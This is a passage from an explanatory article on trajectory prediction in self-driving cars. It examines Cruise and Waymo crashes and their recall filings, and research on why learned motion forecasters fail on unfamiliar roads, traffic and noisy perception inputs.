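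Uber changed its software before it resumed public testing in December 2018. The new version could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road at any point, kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, and no longer suppressed emergency braking. Uber also kept Volvo's own emergency braking system active.

In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross and braked in time. But Uber had changed the software in response to this same crash, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle other unusual crossings. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed action suppression, but it was then testing at no more than 25 miles an hour, compared with 45 before the crash.

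### When the usual movement was the wrong forecast

Driverless cars have also hit vehicles they had detected but whose movements they predicted wrongly. On 3 June 2022, a car from Cruise, the driverless-taxi company later involved in the San Francisco dragging case, began an unprotected left turn, which crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow. Another vehicle was approaching at about 40 mph in a 25 mph zone, in a lane reserved for buses and right turns.

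The Cruise car's software predicted that another vehicle would turn right, into the car's path. The Cruise car braked hard in the junction to avoid a front-end collision, but the other vehicle left its lane, went straight on and hit the right rear of the Cruise car.

In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), Cruise defends the forecast as reasonable because the other vehicle was in the right-turn lane. It says that its car chose the less dangerous of two risks and that the police considered the other party most at fault. But it concedes that the software may not have correctly predicted the other vehicle's sudden change of path or reacted to it sufficiently.

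The vehicle's speed was evidence against a right turn. At 40 miles an hour, a turn with a radius of 10 metres would require a sideways acceleration of 32 m/s², more than three times gravity. Ordinary tyres can provide about a third of that, so the driver would first have had to slow to about 20 miles an hour. Cruise does not report how far away the vehicle was when the software made its forecast, or how much the vehicle's speed affected the forecast.

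A forecaster can combine the lane and the speed using Bayes' theorem. Suppose 95 of every 100 vehicles in such a lane turn right, and those going straight are 20 times as likely as those turning to be travelling at 40 miles an hour near the junction. For a vehicle at that speed, the odds of going straight rise from 5:95 to 100:95, or slightly better than even. A planner with that forecast should avoid actions that are safe only if the vehicle turns, and the self-driving car can wait if it has not yet entered the junction.

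Cruise counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. The rate is very uncertain because it rests on a single event, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about one in 22,000 turns to one in 4.9 million. Most of those turns presumably involved no speeding vehicle in the wrong lane, so the rate does not measure how often the software would fail when there was one.

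After the collision, Cruise temporarily stopped its cars from making these turns and reduced the area where they operated. On 6 July it released software that it said improved predictions in similar conditions. According to Cruise, the new version would have chosen a path that avoided the crash. The recall covered 80 vehicles.

Another Cruise car made a wrong prediction about a bus it could only partly see, and ran into the back of it on 23 March 2023. The bus was articulated, with front and rear sections connected by a joint. The software had detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop, but the rear section then hid the front one, and the bus began to slow down.

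Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) attributes the crash to the software's prediction that the hidden front section of the bus was still moving forward and that the rear would follow. The bus was actually slowing, so the car braked too late.

The software gave more weight to its prediction about the hidden front section than to the evidence from the visible rear. Software does need some way to remember vehicles that are temporarily out of sight, but these two sections were connected, so if the rear was slowing, the front had to be slowing too. The delay matters because the gap closes faster each second. If a bus brakes at 2 m/s² and a car behind it keeps its original speed, the gap has shrunk by 1 metre after one second, 4 metres after two and 9 metres after three.

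Cruise updated all its cars two days after the crash and concluded that the problem would not recur, but its recall filing, which covered 300 vehicles, does not describe the change. The faulty behaviour came with a software release ten weeks earlier, which suggests that the cause was a change in the software rather than a long-standing shortage of recordings of buses. But that release could have included a newly trained model, so the timing does not rule out a problem with the data.

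On 11 December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, straight along the central turning lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right. A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck did not stop, and a second Waymo car hit the pickup too. The difference in speed was low both times, and nobody was injured.

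Waymo writes in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) that its software may have wrongly predicted the motion of a towed vehicle that stayed at an angle and did not follow directly behind the towing vehicle. Waymo does not specify which assumption failed. The software may have assumed that a towed vehicle follows the one pulling it, or that a vehicle moves in the direction it points.

Either assumption works for almost all traffic but could cause a large error here. Suppose the pickup was moving at 10 metres a second with its body turned 20 degrees from its direction of travel. A forecast along the line of its body would place it about 10 metres to one side of its actual path after three seconds, completely outside the lane it was still partly blocking.

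The second collision also shows how a shared fault can affect a fleet. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake, whereas human drivers might have reacted to the pickup in different ways. The two collisions count as a single encounter when estimating how rare the situation is, but the number of collisions depends on how many Waymo cars pass the tow truck before it leaves the road or the company intervenes.

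Waymo described the towing configuration as exceptionally rare. It updated its fleet's software between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024, and filed the recall, which covered 444 vehicles, in February after five discussions with NHTSA. Waymo does not explain how the new software predicts the movement of towed vehicles.

### A child hidden by a queue of cars

Most prediction models extend the tracks of road users that the car has already detected. A child hidden behind a vehicle has no track, so the car can prepare only by assuming that someone might be there.

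A driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, at about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one through the right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo car. She then crossed quickly between that vehicle and a large SUV in front of it.

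The Waymo car was travelling at 17 miles an hour. It braked but hit the girl near its right headlight. She fell, then got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) instead describes the child running from behind a double-parked SUV. The difference could matter for judging what the car should have anticipated, because a queue outside a school at drop-off time is a stronger sign that children may get out than a single parked vehicle on an ordinary street.

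Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the company's car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to less than 6 miles an hour before hitting her. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles an hour. A car has less than a fifth as much kinetic energy at 6 miles an hour as at 14, so the difference could have prevented a serious injury.

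The claim is plausible. If the car and the modelled human both braked at 8 m/s², the two impact speeds imply that the car began braking about a quarter of a second earlier. But the comparison may not show whether 17 miles an hour was a suitable speed. Waymo's published reference model of an attentive driver starts with the same speed and position as Waymo's car. If the company used that model here, it compared how quickly the two would react, but did not consider that a human might have approached more slowly.

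Koopman objects to this earlier choice, arguing in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful human driver would have adjusted in advance. By Waymo's figures, the car braked from 17 to 6 miles an hour. With constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, in this case 17² − 6², or 253. The square root of 253 is 15.9, so a car that began only about 1 mile an hour slower, at just under 16, would have stopped in the same distance.

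This arithmetic assumes that the girl appeared at the same distance from the car and that the brakes worked equally well. Waymo's speeds are approximate, so the threshold could be off by about a mile an hour. Still, driving somewhat slower might have avoided the collision. Passing 50 metres of queuing cars at 12 miles an hour instead of 17 takes less than three seconds longer.

A car cannot drive slowly enough to rule out every such collision. Suppose a child runs at 3 metres a second from a hidden spot 1.5 metres to the side of the car's path. She reaches the path in half a second. If the car needs 0.2 seconds to start braking and then slows at 8 m/s², it can stop in that time only if it was travelling at about 5 miles an hour or less. Cars that passed every parked vehicle at this speed would obstruct traffic. The planner therefore has to estimate how likely it is that someone will emerge,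 and slow the car where the risk is higher.

NHTSA lists several signs of higher risk in Santa Monica: the nearby school, the drop-off hours, other children and a crossing guard. It is investigating whether the car used "appropriate caution" in these circumstances. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco is more favourable to Waymo in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. He points out that Waymo cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many people driving in school zones, and that a faster car would have caused a more severe collision. This is a fair comparison with typical drivers, but Koopman asks what a careful driver would have done.

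It is not yet clear whether the car kept to the speed limit throughout, because investigators have not published its speed in the 15-mile-an-hour zone it had just left. The collision happened about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of that zone, where the limit is 25 miles an hour. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. At 17 miles an hour, it would have left the slower zone about 1.6 seconds before the collision. But it had recently turned at a stop sign and may still have been accelerating.

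NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 January 2026. It covers how an estimated 3,067 vehicles behave near schools, whether they obey speed limits, and how the car responded after the impact. NTSB published preliminary information on 3 March, and NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the case as ongoing. The agency is separately investigating a Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus in Austin, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

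Neither agency has published a cause for the Santa Monica collision or called it a prediction failure. Axios reports that Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who studies automated driving, has asked for the video. The video and the speed data together would help outsiders judge when the child became visible and what the car could have predicted.

### What the public record leaves out

All three recall filings on wrong predictions list the cause only as "NR" (not reported). Cruise and Waymo do not state whether the predictions came from a learned model or handwritten rules, or how many similar situations the training data contained.

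The companies also do not publish the other paths their software predicted. The software may have predicted the correct path but given it a low score, or the planner may have ignored it. These failures could need different fixes. More recordings might help a forecaster that never considered a vehicle going straight from a turning lane, but they would help much less if the forecaster gave that path a 10 percent probability and the planner treated it as zero.

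Investigators can learn much more from a company's records, as they did in the Tempe case. Uber gave NTSB the recorded data and a playback of what the sensors had detected, and investigators used these to reconstruct how the system's classification and predicted path changed. But NTSB's account does not cover the recordings Uber used to train its models.

California's disengagement reports, which companies file when a test car leaves autonomous mode, contain very little detail. Khan and colleagues found only 542 distinct descriptions in the 14,778 reports they sorted, because companies often reused wording. Based on the study's percentages, companies named prediction as the problem in about 3,500 reports, using only about 57 different descriptions.

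If each distinct description is counted only once, prediction's share falls from 24 percent to 10 or 11 percent. A company may repeat a description because the same fault keeps occurring, or because it uses the same wording for many different faults.

The shares also changed sharply between 2022 and 2023, with prediction rising from 19 to 30 percent of all reports and planning falling from 30 to 9 percent. Khan and colleagues note that companies joined and left the programme, updated their systems and changed how they described problems. The figures therefore cannot show that planning improved or prediction got worse.

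Companies also define a reportable disengagement differently. Waymo, for example, simulates what would have happened if the test driver had not intervened, and leaves out cases in which nothing bad would have followed. This removes needless interventions from the count, but makes the count depend on how realistically the simulated road users behave.

The companies wrote so little that Khan and colleagues could distinguish only one kind of prediction problem, incorrect estimation of other road users' behaviour or trajectory, compared with ten kinds of perception problem. The crashes involving the Tempe pedestrian, the vehicle in the turning lane, the bus and the towed pickup would all belong in that category.

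Khan and colleagues recommend that companies use common categories and describe the driving scenario, road, weather and traffic. This would help researchers separate jaywalkers from turning vehicles and compare results between companies.

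## Why do learned forecasts fail on unfamiliar roads and behaviour?

Readers can seldom tell from recall filings whether a wrong prediction came from a learned model. Researchers can study learned forecasts more directly by testing published models. They bend the road in a scene, delete vehicles from it or run the model on scenes from another city, then measure how much the forecasts change.

### From tracks and a map to several paths

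A learned forecaster takes in the recent tracks of road users and a map. *UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024) puts several datasets and models into a common format, which shows what these inputs usually contain. Each model receives two seconds of past motion, sampled ten times a second, and forecasts the next six seconds. For each past moment, it gets the road user's position, velocity, heading and type. The map is a set of points half a metre apart, with labels such as "lane centre", "crosswalk" or "stop sign". The software shifts and rotates the whole scene so that the road user being forecast is at the origin, which gives a left turn similar coordinates wherever it happens.

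The encoder turns each track and each piece of lane into a vector (a list of numbers), then updates every vector with information from the others. Most recent models do this with attention. The network computes a relevance score for each pair of vectors, converts the scores to weights with the softmax function, and adds up the vectors in proportion to those weights. For a car approaching a junction, suppose its lane scores 2, the car ahead scores 1 and a parked car across the street scores 0. The weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Softmax weights never reach zero, so the parked car always has some influence, which becomes negligible only if training pushes its score far below the others.

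The decoder turns the result into several possible trajectories, often six, each with a probability. Many decoders output what statisticians call a Gaussian mixture:

p(future) = π₁N(μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π₆N(μ₆, Σ₆)

Each π is the probability of one candidate, μ is its most likely path, and Σ describes how far the road user may stray from that path.

### Why a single path fails at a junction

Suppose that half the cars at a T-junction turn left and half turn right, and that three seconds later they are 10 metres to the left or right of the approach road. A model that must give a single sideways position *y*, and learns by minimising squared error, has an expected loss of

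½(y − 10)² + ½(y + 10)² = y² + 100

Suppose a model must predict a single position for each car at a junction where half the cars end up 10 metres to the left and half 10 metres to the right. Its average squared error is smallest if it predicts straight ahead, where there is no road. If 70 percent of cars turn left, the best single prediction is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10, or 4 metres to the left, where no car goes either. More recordings of the same junction would not help, because they would only make the average more precise.

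When a model predicts several candidate paths, training can adjust only the one closest to the recorded path. One candidate then settles on a left turn and another on a right turn, but a rare manoeuvre may still get no candidate. Suppose a model has five candidates, and 99 cars in 100 go straight on at various speeds while one turns. If a sixth candidate covers another speed and reduces the error for the straight-going cars by 0.5 metres, the average error falls by almost 0.5 metres. If it covers the turn instead and removes a 20-metre error, the average falls by only 0.2 metres. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) warn that current models can use their candidates for different speeds of the same manoeuvre, with no guarantee of covering every manoeuvre.

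Best-of-k scoring does not account for the probability the model assigned to the closest candidate, so Feng and colleagues use a score called brier-minFDE, where lower is better. It adds (1 − p)² to the closest candidate's final displacement error, where p is that candidate's probability. A candidate that ends 1 metre from the true position scores 1.01 if its probability was 0.9 and 1.81 if it was 0.1. The penalty can never exceed 1, so displacement still makes up most of the score when errors are large.

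### Pedestrians who walk straight on

An early warning about learned forecasters came from *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019). The paper compared neural networks with a rule that needs no training, which assumes that each pedestrian will keep the speed and direction of their last step. The recordings covered 1,950 pedestrians in five places, such as university campuses and shopping streets. The networks learned from four places and forecast the next 4.8 seconds in the fifth. The table gives the average displacement error in metres.

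| Model | All five places | Hotel scene |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| RED (neural network) | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| SR-LSTM (neural network) | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Linear regression | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Simple feed-forward network | 0.74 | 1.59 |
| Basic LSTM network | 0.99 | 2.91 |

The Hotel scene helps explain the result, because most people in it walked up or down the picture, while in the other four scenes most walked across it. The networks had learned the usual direction of travel from the training scenes and applied it to Hotel, where it was wrong. When the researchers gave the feed-forward network relative movements instead of absolute positions, its error on Hotel fell from 1.59 to 0.45 metres. Randomly rotating the training tracks reduced it further, to 0.30 metres.

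Schöller and colleagues also cut the networks' inputs to each pedestrian's latest movement, and the errors hardly changed. Information about other people did not help either. Even when the feed-forward network received the true future positions of each pedestrian's 12 nearest neighbours, its average error was 0.44 metres, compared with 0.42 without them.

Interactions may still matter for a self-driving car despite these results. Most people in the recordings did not have to avoid anyone, so an average over all of them barely reflects the few who did. The test did not include cars, and the researchers suggest that movements involving vehicles may be easier to predict because traffic is more structured. A constant-velocity forecast also fails when a person suddenly turns towards the road, which is the kind of movement a car most needs to anticipate.

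The same study shows that best-of-k scoring can make a method look more accurate than it is. The researchers produced 20 forecasts for each pedestrian by adding random changes of direction to the constant-velocity rule, and counted only the best. The average error fell from 0.39 to 0.28 metres, although the random changes contained no information about where anyone was going. Social GAN, a neural network scored in the same way, had a higher average error of 0.32 metres but did better in three of the five places.

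### Roads that bend where the recordings did not

Models that forecast vehicle motion also use a map, which should show where the road bends. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, tested this with three models trained on Argoverse recordings from Pittsburgh and Miami. They left the road near the car unchanged and, further ahead, shifted the map points sideways to create a single bend, a double bend or a series of curves.

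In one example, the road shifts sideways by 0.002x³ metres x metres into the bend. After 10 metres, it has moved 2 metres to the side and points about 31 degrees away from its old direction. It continues in that direction, and after another 20 metres it is 14 metres from where a straight road would have been.

The altered scenes had to be drivable. A car can take a curve of radius R at a speed of up to about √(μgR), where μ is the friction between tyres and road and g is gravity. The researchers set μ to 0.7 and slowed any car that was going too fast for the sharpest part of the new road. In the example above, the tightest radius is about 13 metres, so the maximum speed is about 34 kilometres an hour.

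For each scene, the researchers searched for the alteration that pushed the most forecast points off the road. The table shows the percentage of scenes in which at least one point left the drivable area.

| Model | Original roads | Altered roads |
|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 1 | 66 |
| WIMP | 1 | 63 |
| DATF | 2 | 82 |
| Rule that follows the lane centre | 0 | 0 |

The lane-following rule shows that the altered roads were passable and that the map contained enough information to stay on them. Bahari and colleagues suspect that the learned models relied too much on past motion. In most of the original recordings, a car's recent path indicated where it was heading, so a model could score well while making little use of the map. In the altered scenes, the car had not yet reached the bend, so its path gave almost no indication of the turn ahead.

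The search picked the worst of many alterations for each scene, so the figures for altered roads are not failure rates for real driving. The researchers looked for similar road shapes on maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico and found real places where LaneGCN's forecast left the road, but they don't report how often this happens. Further training on altered scenes cut LaneGCN's failures from 66 to 46 percent without reducing its accuracy on the original recordings, though the lane-following rule still did far better on this test. A planner could use such a rule to check learned forecasts, as long as it also allows for drivers who do leave the road.

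### Deleting cars that should not matter

Roelofs and colleagues at Google and Waymo tested whether forecasts depend on irrelevant road users. Five people reviewed each scene from Waymo's motion dataset and marked every road user that might influence the driver of the recording car. A road user counted as relevant if at least one reviewer marked it, and on average only 13 percent qualified. The researchers then deleted all the others and had several models forecast the recording car's path again.

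If the deleted road users were irrelevant, the forecast should have stayed the same. For MultiPath++, one of the models, the average best-of-6 error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres. But this average leaves out most of the change, because forecasts that improved offset those that got worse. The error in each scene rose or fell by an average of 0.141 metres, or 37.5 percent of the original average error. Across the models, this figure ranged from about 25 to 38 percent. Most forecasts changed little, but a few changed by more than a metre and some by as much as 8 metres. In one scene, the model's forecast no longer included the right turn that the car made.

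The number of road users removed affects the result. When the researchers removed only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones, the average change across models was 0.051 metres, compared with 0.131 when they removed all the irrelevant ones and 0.145 when they removed the relevant ones. The models could therefore tell relevant from irrelevant road users to some extent. Part of the effect may also come from how empty the altered scenes were, since a busy street missing almost all its parked cars is rare in the training data.

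Some altered forecasts broke the rules of the road shown on the map. Roelofs and colleagues infer from this that the models had used parked and moving cars to work out where the road was. This shortcut fails when a street has no parked cars or the detector misses them. Randomly deleting stationary vehicles during training made one version of MultiPath++ more accurate and less sensitive, reducing its average change from 0.226 to 0.183 metres.

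### Moving a forecaster to another city

Feng and colleagues measured how well forecasters transfer between datasets. They trained each of three models separately on nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo's motion dataset, then tested each trained version on all three datasets. The table gives the brier-minFDE scores of MTR, the largest of the three models and the winner of Waymo's 2022 forecasting challenge.

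| Trained on | Training trajectories | Tested on nuScenes | Argoverse 2 | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 1,800,000 | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |

When tested on Waymo's data, the model trained on nuScenes had about three and a half times the error of the one trained on Waymo. Training on Waymo and testing on nuScenes raised the error only slightly, to 3.10 from the 2.86 achieved by training on nuScenes itself. The other two models, Wayformer and AutoBot, showed a similar pattern.

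Waymo's dataset is much larger, but size does not fully explain its advantage. The researchers repeated the test for AutoBot with 30,000 trajectories from each dataset. The model's average score on the two datasets it had not trained on was 4.2 after training on Waymo's data, 4.9 after Argoverse 2 and 5.7 after nuScenes. Waymo's data contain about twice as large a share of turns as the other two sets. They also contain fewer easy cases, defined as trajectories that a simple extension of past motion predicts well.

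Datasets differ in how their makers process tracks and draw maps, and these differences, rather than differences in traffic, may cause some of the loss in accuracy. To reduce this problem, Feng and colleagues also compared cities within one dataset, nuPlan, using the AutoBot model and 10,000 samples from each city.

| Trained on | Tested on Pittsburgh | Boston | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
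| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

The model trained in Singapore had the worst average, which the researchers expected because people there drive on the left. But the side of the road cannot be the only cause, because the model trained in Boston did worse in Pittsburgh than in Singapore, even though the two US cities have the same basic traffic rules. The differences could come from road layout, speeds, local habits or the choice of routes, and the test does not separate these factors.

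These results are from 2024. Yoo and colleagues' 2026 trial on recordings from India suggests that newer models still misjudge unfamiliar traffic, but it has no score that can be compared with those in the tables.

### What happens when the tracks are wrong

The experiments so far gave the forecasting models clean tracks. In *Towards Motion Forecasting with Real-World Perception Inputs*, Xu, Chambon and colleagues (2024) criticise this conventional practice because it assumes perfect maps, detection and tracking, and so ignores errors from those earlier stages. They found that forecasts become less accurate when the inputs come from a real detector and tracker.

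Small errors in position can quickly become large errors in a forecast. Suppose each detected position has a typical random error of 10 centimetres, and a forecaster computes speed from the last two positions, a tenth of a second apart. The speed is then typically wrong by about 1.4 metres a second, which puts the forecast off by more than 4 metres after three seconds. Fitting a straight line through the positions from a whole second reduces the three-second error to about 0.3 metres, but the forecaster then responds more slowly when the road user changes speed. This is a reason for caution about Schöller and colleagues' finding that older movements are useless. When tracks are noisy, older positions help to average out the noise even if they add no new information about where the person is going.

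Besides adding noise, perception errors can distort or shorten the tracks that the forecaster receives. If a tracker confuses two pedestrians who pass each other, the forecaster receives one track with a sudden change of direction. If a cyclist comes out from behind a van, the track may be only a few tenths of a second long, much shorter than the histories used in training.

If researchers score forecasts only for the road users that the detector finds, missed detections can lower the average error. Suppose a street has 90 road users whose forecasts are off by 1 metre and 10 whose forecasts are off by 6 metres. The average error is 1.5 metres. If the detector misses those 10, the average falls to 1 metre, although the system has become more dangerous.

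*Forecasting from LiDAR via Future Object Detection* (Peri, Luiten and colleagues, 2022) found that simple methods could get misleadingly good scores on the standard forecasting measures when a system has to detect objects as well as forecast their movement. The paper proposed a form of average precision that covers both tasks. Its model skips the usual tracking step and instead detects objects' future positions directly from lidar data, then works backwards to where each object started. Several future positions can lead back to the same car, so the model can represent more than one possible path.

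The survey *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes the general idea of learning one function that maps raw sensor data to future trajectories. Another survey, *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), argues that tests must include detection and tracking errors and that the field still needs a benchmark that does this under realistic conditions.

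### Does a more accurate forecast make a better driver?

Displacement error is the same for all mistakes of the same size, whatever their effect on the car's plan. Suppose a cyclist is 2 metres to the right of a car's path. A forecast that puts the cyclist 2 metres too far right may lead the car to pass too close or too fast. A forecast that is 2 metres too far left puts the cyclist in front of the car and makes it brake unnecessarily. An equal error for a car driving away on another street has no effect on the plan.

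Recorded road users cannot react to the car, so a recording does not show how the surrounding traffic would respond if a forecaster made the car's planner more cautious.

In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in SUMMIT, a simulator where other road users respond to the car. They connected eight forecasters to two planners and ran 50 scenarios for each forecaster. RVO, the simpler planner, picks a speed that avoids the forecast positions. DESPOT compares possible actions under uncertainty and considers how others may respond. The driving score averaged how often the car came within a metre of someone, how fast it progressed and how smoothly it drove.

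A forecaster's average error on fixed recordings had no significant correlation with the car's driving score under either planner, RVO or DESPOT. With DESPOT, the car tended to drive slightly better with less accurate forecasters, though this could easily have been chance. Forecast errors measured while the car was driving in the simulator did correlate strongly with the driving score. Tran and colleagues estimated that the difference between recorded and reactive traffic explained 77 percent of the mismatch between recording error and driving score with RVO, and 70 percent with DESPOT.

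Computing time also mattered because DESPOT uses many forecasts to compare actions, so it can compare fewer actions when the forecaster is slow. The researchers varied how much real time the planner had for each simulated step of 0.03 seconds.

| Forecaster | Time per forecast | Driving score, 0.03 s to plan | Driving score, 1 s to plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.761 |
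| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.779 |
| LSTM | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.766 |
| HiVT | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.753 |
| LaneGCN | 0.024 s | 0.637 | 0.742 |

In 0.03 seconds, the DESPOT planner could make about 30 forecasts by assuming constant velocity, but only one with HiVT, a modern attention-based network. With a full second to plan, the performance gap almost disappeared, but neither HiVT nor LaneGCN, another learned model, outperformed the simple rules.

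The study's results are good evidence that a lower error on a public benchmark is not enough reason to expect safer driving, but they do not prove that cars should use constant velocity. The simulated road users followed a motion model that may be easier to predict than people, and the forecasters received perfect positions. Faster chips would also reduce the time penalty. With only eight forecasters, a correlation has to be above about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate link between recorded accuracy and driving quality.

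### The frozen robot

A car whose forecasts leave out people's reactions to it can also become too cautious to move. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this as the freezing robot problem in their 2010 paper *Unfreezing the Robot*. Suppose a robot must cross a busy square and forecasts each pedestrian's movement separately. If the uncertainty in each forecast grows by half a metre a second, it reaches 2 metres after four seconds. A planner that stays twice that distance from each person's predicted position treats each person as an obstacle 8 metres wide. If people are 5 metres apart, these obstacles overlap and leave no path, so the robot stops.

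Trautman and Krause argued that making forecasts more precise is not enough. In a dense crowd the gaps between people may be narrower than the robot, and then the planner would find no way through even with a perfect forecast of where each person would walk without the robot. People cross such crowds because others make room for them. Trautman and Krause therefore proposed forecasting the robot and the pedestrians together, so that the planner can take this cooperation into account.

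A self-driving car has the same difficulty when it joins slow, dense traffic. It must predict what another driver will do if it edges forward, which may differ from what that driver will do if it waits. Recordings can be misleading here. If drivers made room in 80 percent of the recorded cases in which someone edged forward, many of those cases probably occurred because the other driver had already slowed down. When the other driver has not slowed, the chance of being let in may be far below 80 percent. A planner that relies on cooperation therefore also needs a way to back out if the other driver keeps coming.

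Modelling interactions between road users can also make forecasts more fragile. Roelofs and colleagues tested two versions of the Scene Transformer model, one that forecast all road users together and one that forecast each separately. Deleting irrelevant road users changed the joint version's error by 34.5 percent and the separate version's by 26.6 percent. They suggest that joint forecasting makes the model give more weight to irrelevant road users.

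### Can a car tell when its forecasts are unreliable?

A car could slow down or switch to simpler rules if it could detect that a situation was unlike its training data. In *Forecasting the Past*, De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) test the forecaster on movements the car has already observed, because waiting to compare a forecast with what happens may leave too little time to react.

The method splits each road user's recent track into two halves. The original encoder processes the first half, and an additional decoder forecasts the second, which is already known. Training changes only this extra decoder, so the car's normal forecasts stay the same. The method then calculates the loss for the forecast of the second half, and the gradient of that loss at the input to the decoder's last layer. The warning score is the length of this gradient, which describes how sharply the loss would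 change if that input changed slightly.

A simplified example suggests how the gradient can distinguish a confident mistake from a vague forecast when their losses are similar. For a Gaussian forecast of a single position, the loss is e²/(2σ²) + ln σ, leaving out a constant, where e is the error and σ is the uncertainty the model gave. The gradient with respect to the forecast position has size e/σ². A vague forecast with σ = 1 metre and an error of 2 metres has a loss of 2 and a gradient of 2. A confident forecast with σ = 0.2 metres and an error of 0.54 metres has almost the same loss, but its gradient is 13.5.

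De Vita and colleagues report their results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar scene gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50 percent. They first tested on Shifts, a dataset whose test recordings include two cities, Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv, and kinds of bad weather absent from the training data. The gradient score reached 71.0 percent, compared with 56.8 for the best earlier method and 51.0 for the loss alone.

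For a second test, they removed right turns, left turns or fast driving from Argoverse's training data and checked whether the score flagged them. It reached 71.3, 70.3 and 79.2 percent respectively, again better than the alternatives. But the unfamiliar Argoverse scenes often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, the reverse of what the method assumes. The researchers attribute this to unstable training after removing so much data, and consider the score less reliable there. This is a serious weakness on the road, because engineers cannot know in advance whether a new kind of situation will raise or lower the score.

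In the third test, a learned policy drove a car in a simple traffic simulator. De Vita and colleagues compared 1,000 safe runs with 1,000 that ended in a collision, using the score from one second before impact.

| Scenario | Gradient score | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Intersection | 96.1 | 67.9 |
| Roundabout | 95.8 | 91.1 |

Computing the score took 3 to 4 milliseconds, fast enough for a car that updates its forecasts ten times a second. One second of warning can also be useful. A car travelling at 36 kilometres an hour covers 10 metres in that time, and it can stop in a little over 6 metres if it brakes at 8 m/s².

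An AUROC of 71 percent is still too low for a reliable alarm. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar scenes each follow a bell curve of the same width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5 percent of familiar scenes would catch only about 19 percent of unfamiliar ones. With the intersection's AUROC of 96 percent, such a threshold would catch about 80 percent. But half the simulated runs ended in a collision, whereas collisions on real roads are so rare that nearly all alarms would be false, as with the obstacle detectors described earlier.

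The method also works only if the track already contains something unusual. It may flag a car that has been swerving for two seconds, but it would probably miss a driver who approaches a crossing normally in a town where drivers seldom yield, because the track looks like thousands of others in the training data until the driver should have braked.

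## Do models that learn the whole driving task avoid these failures?

Some of the failures above happened when one module passed its results to the next. For example, Cruise's software did not track the pedestrian's legs, and Uber's software discarded tracking history. An end-to-end model can avoid such losses because it is a single trained network.

A network that learns the whole driving task needs no predefined list of object classes, so a ladder on the road can change its planned path even if ladders were never labelled. The network is trained on the path it plans, so training favours whatever improves the driving, whereas a separately trained detector is usually penalised as much for missing a parked car on another street as for missing one straight ahead.

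All this depends on what the recordings contain. If no driver in them steered around a ladder or anything like it, training gives the network no direct reason to react to one. A network that can use any information may also use the wrong information. *Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states that end-to-end models often lack robust reasoning about cause and effect.

### How small mistakes build up

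Most end-to-end models learn at least partly by imitating recordings of human drivers. When such a model drives, a small steering error can take it into a position that the recordings hardly cover, where a second error is more likely.

Let T be the number of decisions in a drive, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and let ε be the probability that the model chooses a different action from the expert in situations the expert encounters. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the model's expected total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. If each mistake affected only its own step, the excess would be at most Tε.

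Suppose a model makes ten decisions a second and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a first mistake at each one. The table compares a car that recovers immediately with one that never recovers. For the car that never recovers, every decision after the first mistake also counts as a mistake.

| Length of drive | Expected mistakes, immediate recovery | Expected mistakes, no recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s (T = 100) | 0.01 | 0.5 |
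| 100 s (T = 1,000) | 0.1 | 48 |

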